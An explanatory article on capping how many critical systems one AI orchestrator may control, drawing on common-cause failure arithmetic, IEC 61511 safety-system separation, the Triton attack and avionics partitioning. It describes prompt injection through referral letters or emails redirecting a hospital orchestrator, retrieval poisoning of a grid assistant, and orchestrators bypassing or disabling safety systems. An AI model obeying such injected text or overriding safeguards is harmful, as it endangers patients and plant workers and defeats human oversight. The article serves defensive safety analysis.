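# Limits on how many critical systems one AI may control

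## AI orchestrators and failures that spread across systems

An AI orchestrator is an AI model, or a group of AI agents working together, that issues commands to two or more control systems that would otherwise be separate. (An agent is a program in which a model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools.) These control systems are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Large buildings, ships, power networks and factories each contain several control systems. These mostly developed separately, each with its own supplier and maintenance staff, and a fault in one tended not to spread to the others.

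Putting critical systems under one controller can help, because their equipment interacts physically whether or not their computers do. But it also lets a single mistake reach all of them. This raises the policy question of whether to limit how many systems, or how much capacity, one AI may control. Engineers and regulators faced versions of this question long before language models existed, usually about shared computers or shared operators.

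One model on a hospital campus might be able to change the cooling plant, the backup power, the lifts and the allocation of beds. Each of these is a domain, meaning a set of equipment with its own function and hazards. (Bed allocation fits this definition loosely, but sending a patient to the wrong ward also has physical consequences.) On a hot afternoon, the model could cool the operating theatres early, postpone a generator test, reserve two lifts for patient transfers and direct new admissions towards the cooler wing. These actions would be hard to coordinate across four separate controllers. The model's span of control, meaning the number of domains or the amount of capacity it can change, is four domains here.

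### From the model to the valve

A language model produces text, and text does not move a valve. Suppose the model's output is a request for colder water in the theatre wing. The request passes through several layers:

1. A software interface turns the text into one of a fixed set of operations, such as "set chilled-water temperature", and rejects any operation that the model has no permission to use. In *OptAgent* (2026), a framework for building operations, eleven language-model agents each have a configuration file that lists the agent's role and the tools it may call.
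2. A supervisory system, here the building management system, receives the operation and passes it on over the building's network. That network may use BACnet, a protocol that links heating and cooling with lighting, security, fire safety and access control, according to *IoT-Driven Building Energy Management Systems (BEMS) for Net Zero Energy Buildings* (2026).
3. A local controller near the chiller takes the new temperature as its target. It repeatedly compares the target with a sensor reading and calculates how far the valve should open.
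4. The valve moves. In the backup power domain, the last link would be a circuit breaker.

Each layer can stop a bad command, and a limit inside the local controller still holds even when the model's output is nonsense. But the local controller only has data on its own domain. A request for water at 6°C can be well within the chiller's limits and still be a mistake, for example if the generators are about to take over the load and cannot run the chillers at full power.

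How much harm an orchestrator can do depends on what it may send down this path. With read access, it receives data and sends nothing. With advisory authority, it drafts a recommendation and a person acts on it. With authority over setpoints (the target values that local controllers pursue), it changes equipment indirectly, at a pace set by the local controller. With direct control, it opens the valve or trips the breaker itself. Only the last two let it actuate equipment, that is, change the equipment's physical state. One orchestrator can hold different authority in different domains, such as setpoint authority for cooling, advisory authority for beds and read access for backup power.

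Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of oversight. The AI may run without routine human involvement inside predefined safety constraints, run under a supervisor who can interrupt it, need a person's approval before each high-impact action, or work within goals, limits and escalation rules that people set. They would accept full automation for jobs like millisecond load balancing in a power grid, where people are too slow to act, but want human approval before an AI restores or reconfigures service.

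An AI system labeled "advisory" may still come to control decisions. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an analyst's opinion article, describes recommendation tools that gradually become the real decision-makers as operators get used to their outputs. The article gives no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible.

### How much AI already controls

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, October 2024) reviewed reported uses of AI in the US financial, water and energy sectors and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). Older kinds of machine learning had a limited role there, and operators held back partly because they feared causing errors in critical equipment.

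Research has since moved closer to direct control of equipment. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes agents that respond to an occupant's complaint about a stuffy room by changing airflow and setpoints. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (September 2026), a review covering heating, ventilation and air conditioning, sets out minimum requirements for any deployment, including hard-coded safety constraints outside the language model, an operator override that works when the model is unavailable, and prior testing on real building data. These seem to be conditions for a technology that is now entering plant rooms, and probably don't describe settled practice.

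Public counts of sites where a language model can control equipment are hard to find. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, report that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring it are maturing. Some of that use is undocumented. Of the 226 sources the review included, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 with how failures spread from system to system. (A source could count under more than one heading.) Thapa and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing AI-driven cascades. The case for or against a limit therefore has to rely on engineering reasoning and comparisons with older technologies that have the same structure.

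### What separate systems can still share

Two control systems can share hardware, such as a computer or a power supply, a network, or a decision-maker, meaning whatever selects the commands. Engineers have good methods for isolating the first two. They can install separate computers or partition a shared one so that one function cannot disturb another, and they can put firewalls between networks.

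Physically isolated systems can still fail together if one AI orchestrator controls them all. A hospital's chillers and lifts might have their own computers in different buildings, on separate networks linked only by the orchestrator that commands both. If a faulty weather feed reports 10°C outside when the temperature is 35°C, the orchestrator could reduce the cooling, release the reserved lifts and fill the hottest wing with patients. Every computer would be working, and every firewall would let the commands through because they come from an authorised source. Thapa and colleagues describe this as coupling in the software layer that bypasses physical isolation.

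Their own example comes from the power grid. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant that retrieves engineering manuals and incident tickets, and an attacker corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that seems plausible but is unsafe, and a tired human operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step relies on an ordinary feature of such assistants.

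In reliability engineering, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* divides the shared cause of a multiple failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause explains why an item failed, and the coupling factor explains why several did. Examples of coupling factors include the same hardware, software, staff, procedures and location. In the hospital, the bad weather feed is the root cause and the orchestrator is the coupling factor. Replacing the feed removes that root cause, but another one could still make several systems fail through the orchestrator. Two orchestrators built on the same model would still have part of that coupling, since a flaw in the model could affect both.

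### The arithmetic of shared failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several systems fail. It differs from a cascade, in which one system fails and shifts its load to the next, which then fails too. An orchestrator could produce either, but common-cause failures are easier to quantify.

The usual tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides an item's failures into those that affect the item alone and those that strike the whole group at once. The factor β is the fraction that strikes the whole group. If each item fails with probability p over some period, the shared cause occurs with probability βp, and each item also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p. For n items, the probability that all of them fail together is then about

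βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The bracketed part is usually tiny, which leaves roughly βp.

Take the four hospital domains, with p = 0.01 for each:

| Arrangement | β | All four fail | At least one fails | Expected number of failed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent controllers | 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 0.1 | about 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.04 |
| One orchestrator whose failure disables all four | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

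Compared with separation, even modest sharing makes the loss of all four domains 100,000 times as likely, and a single orchestrator makes it a million times as likely. The expected number of failed domains is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 in every row, because it is the sum of the four failure probabilities whether or not the failures coincide. With β = 0.1, for instance, shared failures contribute 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 and separate failures 4 × 0.009 = 0.036. However, separation makes at least one failure about four times as likely as it is under one orchestrator.

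Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of domains lost. If losing four at once were exactly four times as bad as losing one, separation would not reduce expected harm. In a hospital, however, one loss can make another worse. Staff can cope without cooling in one wing if they can move the patients, but they can hardly move them without lifts. If we assume, purely for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of domains lost, expected harm is about 0.041 units with independent controllers and 0.16 with one orchestrator. That fourfold difference is probably a fairer measure of what separation is worth than a factor of a million, unless losing everything at once is catastrophic in a way that no smaller loss is.

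Rausand points out in *Common Cause Failures* that the model holds the total failure rate constant, so lowering β automatically raises the rate of independent failures. Yet removing a shared cause should remove some failures altogether, and an alternative, the C-factor model, lets the total fall. The constant 0.04 in the original model is thus partly an assumption. The original model also allows a shared cause to hit either one item or all of them, whereas a real orchestrator might mishandle two domains out of four.

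An orchestrator could also be more reliable than the controllers it replaces. If it failed a tenth as often, the expected number of failed domains would fall to 0.004, but all four domains would still fail together 100,000 times as often as they would under independent controllers.

Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, gives realistic β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. The table's value of 0.1 (10%) is at the top of the range. These figures apply to redundant channels that do the same job, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for an AI model controlling different jobs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) had to adapt the beta factor method even for conventional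 software, and their version considers the software attributes that make redundant components fail together.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The beta-factor model counts items that cannot do their job, but an orchestrator can also cause harm while every part works as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety to argue that accidents involving AI can come from interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

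The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, inspired by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that nobody can foresee all the ways their parts may interact. If they are also tightly coupled, a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine into a large one, which is why Perrow called these accidents normal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the theory to AI. Sharma and Pursiainen apply it to infrastructure and add that electricity and communications often act as hubs through which failures escalate.

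An orchestrator couples its domains more tightly. Suppose the hospital's model reduces cooling in a half-empty wing to save power. It then sees free beds in that wing, assigns new patients there, and sends the lifts to serve it. Each command stays within its own domain's limits, but together they put the patients in the warmest rooms on the campus. Before the orchestrator, several people in different offices would have had to go along with these steps, and one of them might have objected.

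Perrow's theory gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate how many domains are too many. It also doesn't settle whether an orchestrator makes things worse on balance. A model with data from all four domains might catch a dangerous interaction that four separate controllers would miss, which is a serious argument for having an orchestrator. Extra safeguards also have a drawback, since each one adds parts that can interact in new ways.

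### Attackers

So far p has stood for accidents, but an attacker chooses the moment and the target, and would prefer the account with access to the most equipment. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December 2026, describes AI-enabled campaigns against organisations in multiple critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, under an executive order.) Many of the recent attacks used ARTEX, an automated hacking tool. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that ARTEX campaigns have targeted energy, healthcare and manufacturing, among other industries. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on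 infrastructure organisations.

The FBI describes reconnaissance, password guessing and data theft, which fall well short of tripping a breaker, but two of its recommendations apply directly to orchestrators. Attackers now hijack service accounts and the access tokens that programs use, so the FBI wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that cover a narrow task. An orchestrator's credentials are broad. If an attacker steals a token that works in all four hospital domains, β in the beta-factor model is 1.

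The FBI also warns that hidden instructions in outside material, such as emails and customer tickets, can trick an internal AI tool into taking unauthorised actions. It advises that any system that reads untrusted information should be unable to change system settings without human validation. In the hospital, a model that allocates beds has to read referral letters from outside. If the same model controls the chillers, instructions hidden in a letter could cause it to change their settings.

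### Three kinds of limit

The simplest response is to limit the number of domains one orchestrator may control. A rule might let one orchestrator control cooling and lifts but require a different controller for backup power. Inspectors can check such a rule easily, and it directly reduces the risk of losing several systems at once. However, it ignores the size of each domain. Losing four domains in a small clinic would matter less than losing backup power across twenty hospitals. An operator could also satisfy the rule by redrawing the boundaries between domains.

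A limit on the size of the consequence is based on how much could be lost at once, measured in megawatts, hospital beds or people affected. It usually takes the form of a consequence threshold, a level of possible loss above which a shared controller must meet stricter requirements. This handles the case of the twenty hospitals properly, but somebody has to estimate the loss in advance, including losses from combinations of domains, which Perrow argues people are bad at foreseeing. Thapa and colleagues recommend a related approach called "bounded deployment", in which an organisation restricts an AI system's authority, its connections and the reach of its possible consequences.

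A limit can let the orchestrator run all four domains but bar it from switching off, retuning or bypassing the independent protection in any of them. Independent protection is a safeguard that still works when the controller it guards against has failed or given a wrong command. Process plants use safety instrumented systems for this purpose, and the hard-coded constraints in the September 2026 review of building AI serve a similar purpose. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology that several countries' cybersecurity agencies issued in December 2025 is also relevant.

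Unlike separation, protection lowers the expected number of harmed domains as well as the chance of simultaneous harm. Suppose that one orchestrator sends a dangerous command to all four domains with probability 0.01, and that each domain has a safeguard that fails to respond one time in a hundred. The expected number of harmed domains drops from 0.04 to 0.0004. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability of harm in all four is one in ten billion. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, it rises to about one in 100,000, still a thousand times lower than with no protection. These benefits disappear if the orchestrator can disable the safeguards.

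A safeguard usually protects people and equipment by stopping something, as when a chiller shuts down because of high pressure. If the safeguards in all four domains trip together, the hospital is undamaged but has no cooling or lifts. Each domain therefore also needs a fallback state, a predefined condition that it enters when normal control is lost. In this state, the chiller's local controller returns to a standard temperature, the lifts respond to their own buttons, and staff assign beds by hand. Backup power is the hardest of the four domains because the danger there is the loss of service, which a safeguard cannot prevent by switching the equipment off.

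## Process plants: separate control and safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants already let one controller run a great deal of dangerous equipment. Engineers accept this because a separate system can shut the process down if the controller fails. The main rules for that separation are in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 applies the general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, to industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and non-nuclear power generation. It also sets a numerical limit on how much a safety analysis may rely on one controller.

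### An overpressure trip

Take a vessel that receives gas through an inlet pipe and releases it through an outlet valve. The basic process control system (BPCS) runs the vessel in normal operation. It reads a pressure transmitter, compares the reading with a target of, say, 10 bar, and moves the outlet valve accordingly. If that valve sticks shut, gas keeps arriving and the pressure climbs. Several safeguards then act in turn (the pressures are only illustrative):

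1. At 12 bar, the BPCS sounds an alarm, and an operator can cut the flow by hand.
2. At 14 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) closes a shutoff valve on the inlet. It uses its own transmitter, its own valve and its own logic solver, the computer that runs the trip logic.
3. At 16 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the gas. No computer takes part.

Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows the same order of operator alarm, automatic trip and mechanical action. According to IEC (2003), in guidance to the standard's first edition, some vessels may need only a relief valve and no automatic trip. The SIS is used where the valve is too small or the plant must avoid a release to the atmosphere.

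Engineers call the whole path from the transmitter to the shutoff valve a safety instrumented function, and they rate it by how often it fails when it is needed. A function that fails on one demand in 500 (0.002) has a risk reduction factor of 500.

The basic process control system (BPCS) acts every second, and staff retune it constantly. The safety instrumented system (SIS) may go years without having to act, so it can be simple and hard to change. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current edition of IEC 61511's first part, defines the BPCS as a system that makes the equipment operate in the desired manner but performs no safety instrumented function. An AI orchestrator that adjusts pressures and flows is therefore part of the BPCS.

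### What the standard requires

The central rule on separation is clause 11.2.4, which applies when a plant's BPCS isn't built to meet IEC 61511, as is nearly always the case. It requires the SIS to be separate from the BPCS and independent of it "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the US committee that works on the standard, calls this backpedalling. The clause seems at first to demand complete separation, but the qualification allows some sharing. A note to the clause allows the BPCS to use SIS devices if a BPCS failure cannot compromise the safety function.

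Clause 11.2.10 is stricter about devices whose failure would both create a danger and disable the protection against it. It prohibits the BPCS and the SIS from sharing such a device unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose the two systems on the gas vessel shared one pressure transmitter, and it stuck at 8 bar. The BPCS would close the outlet valve to raise the pressure, and the SIS would not trip because its reading would stay at 8 bar.

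Clause 9.4 also requires designers to assess whether a common cause could disable several protection layers at once, or a layer and the BPCS, and to show that this is sufficiently unlikely. They must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common-cause failures. Even separate devices can fail together. In an example from Kenexis, two flow transmitters have separate connections to the same pipe, but the same dirty fluid can plug both.

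The most important rule for an orchestrator is probably in clause 11.7, on interfaces. When the SIS exchanges data with the BPCS or other equipment, neither the link nor the equipment at the other end may adversely affect any safety instrumented function. An orchestrator that could switch off the trip through that link would breach this rule, even though the committee wrote it without language models in mind.

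Much of the practical detail is only advice. Notes to the clauses list parts that an assessor can consider, including processors, networks, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. The guidance in the second part of the standard recommends access controls on any protective function inside the BPCS, and approval before anyone bypasses it. The standard doesn't require different suppliers or separate rooms. The whole document is also voluntary in a sense, because IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, and process-safety regulations take precedence over them. A plant has to meet the requirements to claim conformity, but only a law, a regulator or a contract can oblige it to meet them.

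### Five reasons to separate

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group that takes part in drafting these standards, lists the usual reasons for keeping the two systems apart:

1. A BPCS fault is less likely to affect the SIS, because the two have fewer common causes and systematic errors.
2. Staff keep the freedom to change, maintain and test the BPCS, which they do far more often than they change the SIS.
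3. Assessors can validate the SIS more easily.
4. Changes to BPCS functions or data do not reach the SIS, which helps with access control and cybersecurity.
5. Engineers need less analysis to show that both systems are properly designed and managed.

Several of these concern the work of proving safety, and AI probably strengthens them. A supplier may replace the model inside an orchestrator several times a year. If the model and the trip logic ran as one system, each replacement could reopen the safety assessment. Marszal argues similarly that a plant that treated its ordinary controller (BPCS) as an SIS would need approval and paperwork for every setpoint change, which would generally make the plant impossible to run. An orchestrator that adjusts setpoints every few minutes could hardly work under those rules.

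### From air gap to common controller

The 61508 Association describes four architectures, one of them in two versions. The table lists them in order of how much the control and safety systems share, from least to most.

| Architecture | What the BPCS and SIS share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No data connection | Logic solvers, input and output modules, networks, engineering software and workstations |
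| Interfaced | A simple data link between the logic solvers | Everything else |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes similar hardware | Logic solvers, input and output modules, workstations |
| Integrated, with one workstation | The network, the engineering workstation and more of its tools | Logic solvers, input and output modules |
| Common | The logic solver, and in some designs the input and output network and rack | Input and output modules, and in some products the processors inside the logic solver |

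An orchestrator connected to the BPCS of an air-gapped plant has no electronic path to the SIS. In an interfaced plant it has a narrow one, typically a serial link that carries a fixed set of messages and cannot route other traffic. A common network gives it a much wider path, which firewalls then have to close. (Dividing a plant into security zones is the subject of another standard, IEC 62443.)

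Sharing an engineering workstation between the control and safety systems reduces their separation more than it seems to. Engineers use the workstation to write the programs that the logic solvers run, so whoever controls it may be able to change both the control logic and the safety trip that protects against control failures. Access protection normally prevents inadvertent changes to the safety instrumented system (SIS), and a plant can still buy two workstations. In the common architecture, control and safety code may even run on the same processor, and the plant relies on certified mechanisms within the device to keep them separate.

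Integration has an advantage over an air gap. The supplier of an integrated product has to address common causes of failure explicitly, usually by building in diverse hardware or software, and a third party certifies the result. With an air gap, engineers tend to assume that two suppliers and two design teams will make different mistakes. But one team may engineer and maintain both parts of an integrated system, so the Association advises separate documents, separate test procedures and preferably separate engineers. In 2017 it described air gaps as a legacy concept, integrated systems as increasingly prevalent and common systems as still few in number.

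An AI agent that wrote or maintained the programs for both systems would defeat part of the purpose of that advice. If the agent misunderstood the process, both programs could contain the same error, even with the logic solvers in separate cabinets.

### The limit on credit for a BPCS

A basic process control system (BPCS) can protect a plant as well as control it, and operators want to count that protection in a layer of protection analysis. The analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, by the failure probability of each independent safeguard.

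Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction claimed for a protection layer in the basic process control system (BPCS) to at most 10, so the analysis must assume that the layer fails at least one time in ten when it is needed. To claim more, a plant must design and manage the BPCS to the standard's requirements.

Clause 9.3.4 limits how many protection layers an analyst may claim for a BPCS that does not conform to the standard. The analyst may claim "no more than one BPCS protection layer" if the BPCS started the accident scenario, and at most two if something else did.

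Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, and in some refinery units that would release toxic and flammable gas at high pressure. The SIS can put the fire out, but a restart is slow and expensive, so some plants add a BPCS function that turns the burners down to a minimum when the flow is low. The BPCS also sounds an alarm if the tubes get too hot, so that an operator can step in. When a pump with no connection to the BPCS fails, the analyst may count both BPCS safeguards, for a combined factor of 100. When the BPCS's own flow control fails, the analyst may count only one. In practice that would have to be the alarm, since turning down the burners usually depends on the same flow sensor as the failed control loop.

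Complete independence would allow only one item in each scenario to depend on the BPCS. According to Kenexis, the committee thought that too restrictive. Marszal also defends the limit of two with fault-tree analysis, a method that traces how component failures combine. Two BPCS layers that share only the processor can still reach a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents further layers from raising it to 1,000.

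Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Let the shared processor fail on 0.002 of demands, and let the separate parts of each layer fail on 0.08. The probability that n layers all fail is

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.08ⁿ

One layer gives a risk reduction factor of about 12, two give about 120 and three give about 400. Adding more layers can't raise the factor above 500, because the layers share a processor that fails one time in 500. This is the common-cause problem that the beta-factor model describes, and engineers have based a rule on it.

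A note to clause 9.3.5 excludes a hot backup (a second controller ready to take over) as a way around the limit, because it shares components and firmware with the primary. A hot backup also takes over only if the plant detects that the primary has failed. A standby copy of an AI model would presumably be no better, since it would tend to make the same mistake and nothing would trigger the switch.

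Clause 8.2.2 also says that an analyst may not assume that a BPCS outside the standard itself causes dangerous failures less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about 0.09 times a year. Kenexis describes this as probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. Under this rule, an analyst could not use a supplier's claim that its AI controller is far more reliable unless the controller had been developed to the standard's requirements.

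Engineers therefore already use a numerical limit on reliance on one controller, but it is narrower than a limit on span of control. The clause restricts how many times an analyst may count the BPCS as a safeguard in one accident scenario. The BPCS may still run any number of loops, pumps and valves. An equivalent rule for an orchestrator would let it control the heater's flow, manage the heater's alarms and turn down the burners, but the operator could not count these as three separate safeguards.

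### When the controller can disable the trip

Return to the gas vessel, and suppose that control failures that would overpressurise it occur 0.1 times a year, close to the minimum in clause 8.2.2. The SIS fails on 0.002 of demands. If the two are independent, and ignoring the relief valve for now, the vessel bursts

0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 times a year

or about once in 5,000 years.

Now let an orchestrator run the BPCS, and suppose that in 5% of its control failures it also disables the SIS. In those cases every failure leads to the accident. In the other 95%, the SIS works as before:

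0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0052 times a year

That is about once in 190 years, or 26 times as often. Nobody has measured the 5%, and the true figure for a well-designed plant could be far lower. But even if the orchestrator disabled the SIS in only 0.2% of its failures, the accident rate would double. To keep the increase below about 10%, that fraction would have to be under 0.02%, or one control failure in 5,000.

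If the SIS failed a tenth as often, the rate with the orchestrator would fall only from 0.0052 to 0.0050, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from occasions when the SIS is off. Making the orchestrator's control failures ten times rarer, at 0.01 a year, would help more, but the rate would be about 0.0005, still 2.6 times the original. In this example, a tenfold gain in the AI's reliability doesn't make up for a 5% chance of losing the safeguard in a control failure, which bears on the argument that a sufficiently reliable AI needs less separation.

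The IEC calls failures dependent when their joint probability is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. An orchestrator could make control and safety failures dependent through a single error. If it wrongly concluded that the pressure transmitters read too high, it would let the real pressure rise and might also request a bypass of the SIS to prevent what it took to be a false trip.

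An AI orchestrator may be able to request changes to the safety instrumented system (SIS) through the basic process control system (BPCS). Kenexis names two kinds of command that routinely pass from the BPCS to the SIS: bypasses, which disable part of the SIS during maintenance or testing, and resets, which prepare it to run again after a trip. Plants can make these commands safer with measures such as hardwired switches. If a bypass takes effect only while a person holds a physical switch, the orchestrator can't complete it alone. This seems much easier than making the model reliable enough to control bypasses by itself, but it depends on the person having some independent basis for deciding whether to hold the switch.

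The relief valve also helps, because no software command can bypass it. If it fails one time in a hundred, the accident rate with the orchestrator falls to about once in 19,000 years. The accident is still 26 times as likely with the orchestrator as without it, but the valve makes both rates a hundred times lower.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers gained remote access to an SIS engineering workstation at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They used it to put malware, later named Triton, onto safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. The malware could rewrite the controllers' programs. The controllers had a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but it was set to allow reprogramming.

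The attack caused no explosion and no known injuries. Some of the controllers detected a fault, entered their safe state and shut the process down, which led investigators to the malware. FireEye, the security firm that disclosed the attack in December 2017, thought the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident. A US indictment made public in 2022 accuses an employee of a Russian state research institute of taking part in the attack and alleges that there were two emergency shutdowns.

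The plant had a dedicated SIS, but the attackers got in through the equipment that engineers use to maintain it. A separate logic solver offers limited protection if a remotely accessible workstation can reprogram it. If the same workstation also programs the BPCS, an attacker with one stolen login could both raise the pressure and disable the trip. In the worked example, the 5% would then become 100%. Guidance issued by the 61508 Association in the same month as FireEye's disclosure also described a shared workstation as a challenge where the BPCS and SIS are in separate security zones.

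An orchestrator with engineering access would hold that kind of login permanently. Triton involved human attackers, so it is little evidence of how often an AI would misuse such access by mistake, but it does show that this access can be used to reach the safety system in a real plant. It is also some evidence for independent protection, since the controllers' own checks triggered a shutdown when the safety system was attacked.

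### One controller and many plants

IEC 61511 deals with risk one hazard at a time. Suppose a company puts ten plants under one orchestrator, and each plant keeps its own safety instrumented system, which the orchestrator has no access to. The expected burst rate for each vessel is still about 0.0002 per year. No clause caps the number of plants under one orchestrator, so the company can meet the standard with ten or a hundred.

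If the orchestrator's failures hit all ten plants together, the expected number of accidents stays at 0.002 a year. About 98% of the time, all ten trips would work and nobody would be hurt. But all ten plants would shut down at once, and restarting them can take a long time. The standard mainly protects people and the environment, though companies may also use it to protect assets. It doesn't require anyone to keep supplying fuel or water-treatment chemicals to a region that depends on those plants.

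Emergency services could also face several accidents at once. The outermost layer in the standard's diagram of protection layers, which engineers call the onion, is the community's emergency response. Neighbouring plants may depend on the same fire brigade, and an analysis of one plant at a time can easily miss that.

The standard does require more as the necessary risk reduction increases. Under clauses 9.2.5 to 9.2.7, if instrumented systems would have to reduce a hazard's risk by a factor of more than 10,000, the company must look for ways to change the process or add other kinds of protection. If the instrumented systems would still have to reduce the risk by that much, the company must carry out a quantitative assessment that includes common-cause failures. This works somewhat like a consequence threshold, but it considers the harm from only one hazardous event. A version for orchestrators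 would have to add up the losses across every plant that one controller could stop or damage.

### AI in the functional safety standards

In February, IEC (2026) published a set of IEC 61511 documents that still contained the 2016 edition of the first part, with its 2017 amendment. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is closer to revision. Voting on the third edition of its general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

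The new edition clarifies which kinds of AI it covers, using classes from TR 5469, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody can yet identify methods that would establish the necessary properties. IEC's 2025 draft of the general requirements applies to class I, and to class II when combined with a further specification, TS 22440. It does not list class III software as covered, though the final text may differ. A large language model would probably be in class III today, so this standard would provide no way to qualify it for a safety function.

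An orchestrator would normally work outside the safety function, and TR 5469 sorts such uses by their effect on that function. Usage level C is for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, for instance by changing how often the process needs it. Level D is for AI that has no effect because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. An orchestrator that sets pressures on the gas vessel fits level C, since poor control causes more trips. One that can also bypass the SIS doesn't fit the scheme well, because it can turn off the safety function without being part of it. TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements.

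TS 22440 is meant to supply those requirements. BSI, the British standards body, explains the project by noting that existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, the specification will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The gas vessel has the second arrangement once an orchestrator runs the BPCS. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026. The published scope of the first part mentions no limit on how many plants or systems one AI may control.

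## Aircraft: partitioned functions on shared computers

Airliner manufacturers have moved many functions onto shared computers, unlike process plants, which mostly keep control and protection on separate ones. The manufacturers rely on partitioning to keep those functions from interfering with one another. Aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures also limits which functions a manufacturer may combine.

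### From one computer per function to shared cabinets

Early digital airliners had a federated architecture, in which each function, such as the autopilot, flight management or the cockpit displays, had its own computer system and exchanged only data with the others. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study sponsored by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that a fault in one function's computer is unlikely to spread because the functions share so little. Designers can also make each function detect and tolerate an erratic data source.

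Giving each function its own computers took a lot of hardware. According to Rushby, the major functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors in total. There were typically four or more copies of the computer for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot, two for flight management and one for the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. Each system added weight and needed power, cooling and maintenance. Most systems ran on their own type of computer, so suppliers could rarely reuse software.

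Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one computer system that contains duplicate hardware. On the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, two cabinets ran functions including the cockpit displays, flight management and maintenance. The Boeing 787 went further, with two cabinets of general-purpose processors and a shared network that links them to equipment around the aircraft. Boeing said in 2007 that this approach had made the 787's avionics about 2,000 pounds (900 kg) lighter than those of comparable earlier aircraft. But Boeing kept the 777's primary flight computers, which turn the pilots' inputs into commands for the control surfaces, outside the shared cabinets.

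Shared processors also make better use of spares. Take three functions that each need two working processors. If the aircraft must be able to take off with any one processor broken, separate systems need a spare each, or nine processors in total. A shared pool needs seven. (Rushby notes that the IMA systems of the time could assign functions to processors only at startup.)

Rushby's argument about coordination matters more for AI orchestrators. In the federated design, the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, the angle of the nose, but thrust and pitch each affect both speed and altitude. When the autopilot raised the nose, the aircraft slowed, the autothrottle added thrust, the flight path changed and the autopilot corrected again. Lambregts, whom Rushby quotes, says every pilot knows this problem and that turbulence could make it unacceptable. Boeing added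 a mode to the 757 and 767 to deal with related problems, but the mode's logic depended on assumptions that didn't always hold, and in several incidents it failed to carry out the pilot's command properly.

Rushby attributes this division of functions largely to historical accident. The division produced complicated modes that confused pilots, and Rushby links such confusion to numerous fatal crashes. This is a good argument for an orchestrator, since separate controllers for closely coupled equipment can cause accidents. However, to coordinate the autopilot and autothrottle, engineers have to redesign the control logic so that one function manages both, as well as put them on one computer. Partitioning doesn't make that merged function safe.

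### How partitioning works

On a shared computer, a faulty program could monopolise the processor, corrupt another program's memory or send commands to another function's actuators. Rushby's standard for partitioning is that it should contain faults as well as separate computers would. Engineers give each program a partition, with its own fixed share of the machine, and protect it in four ways:

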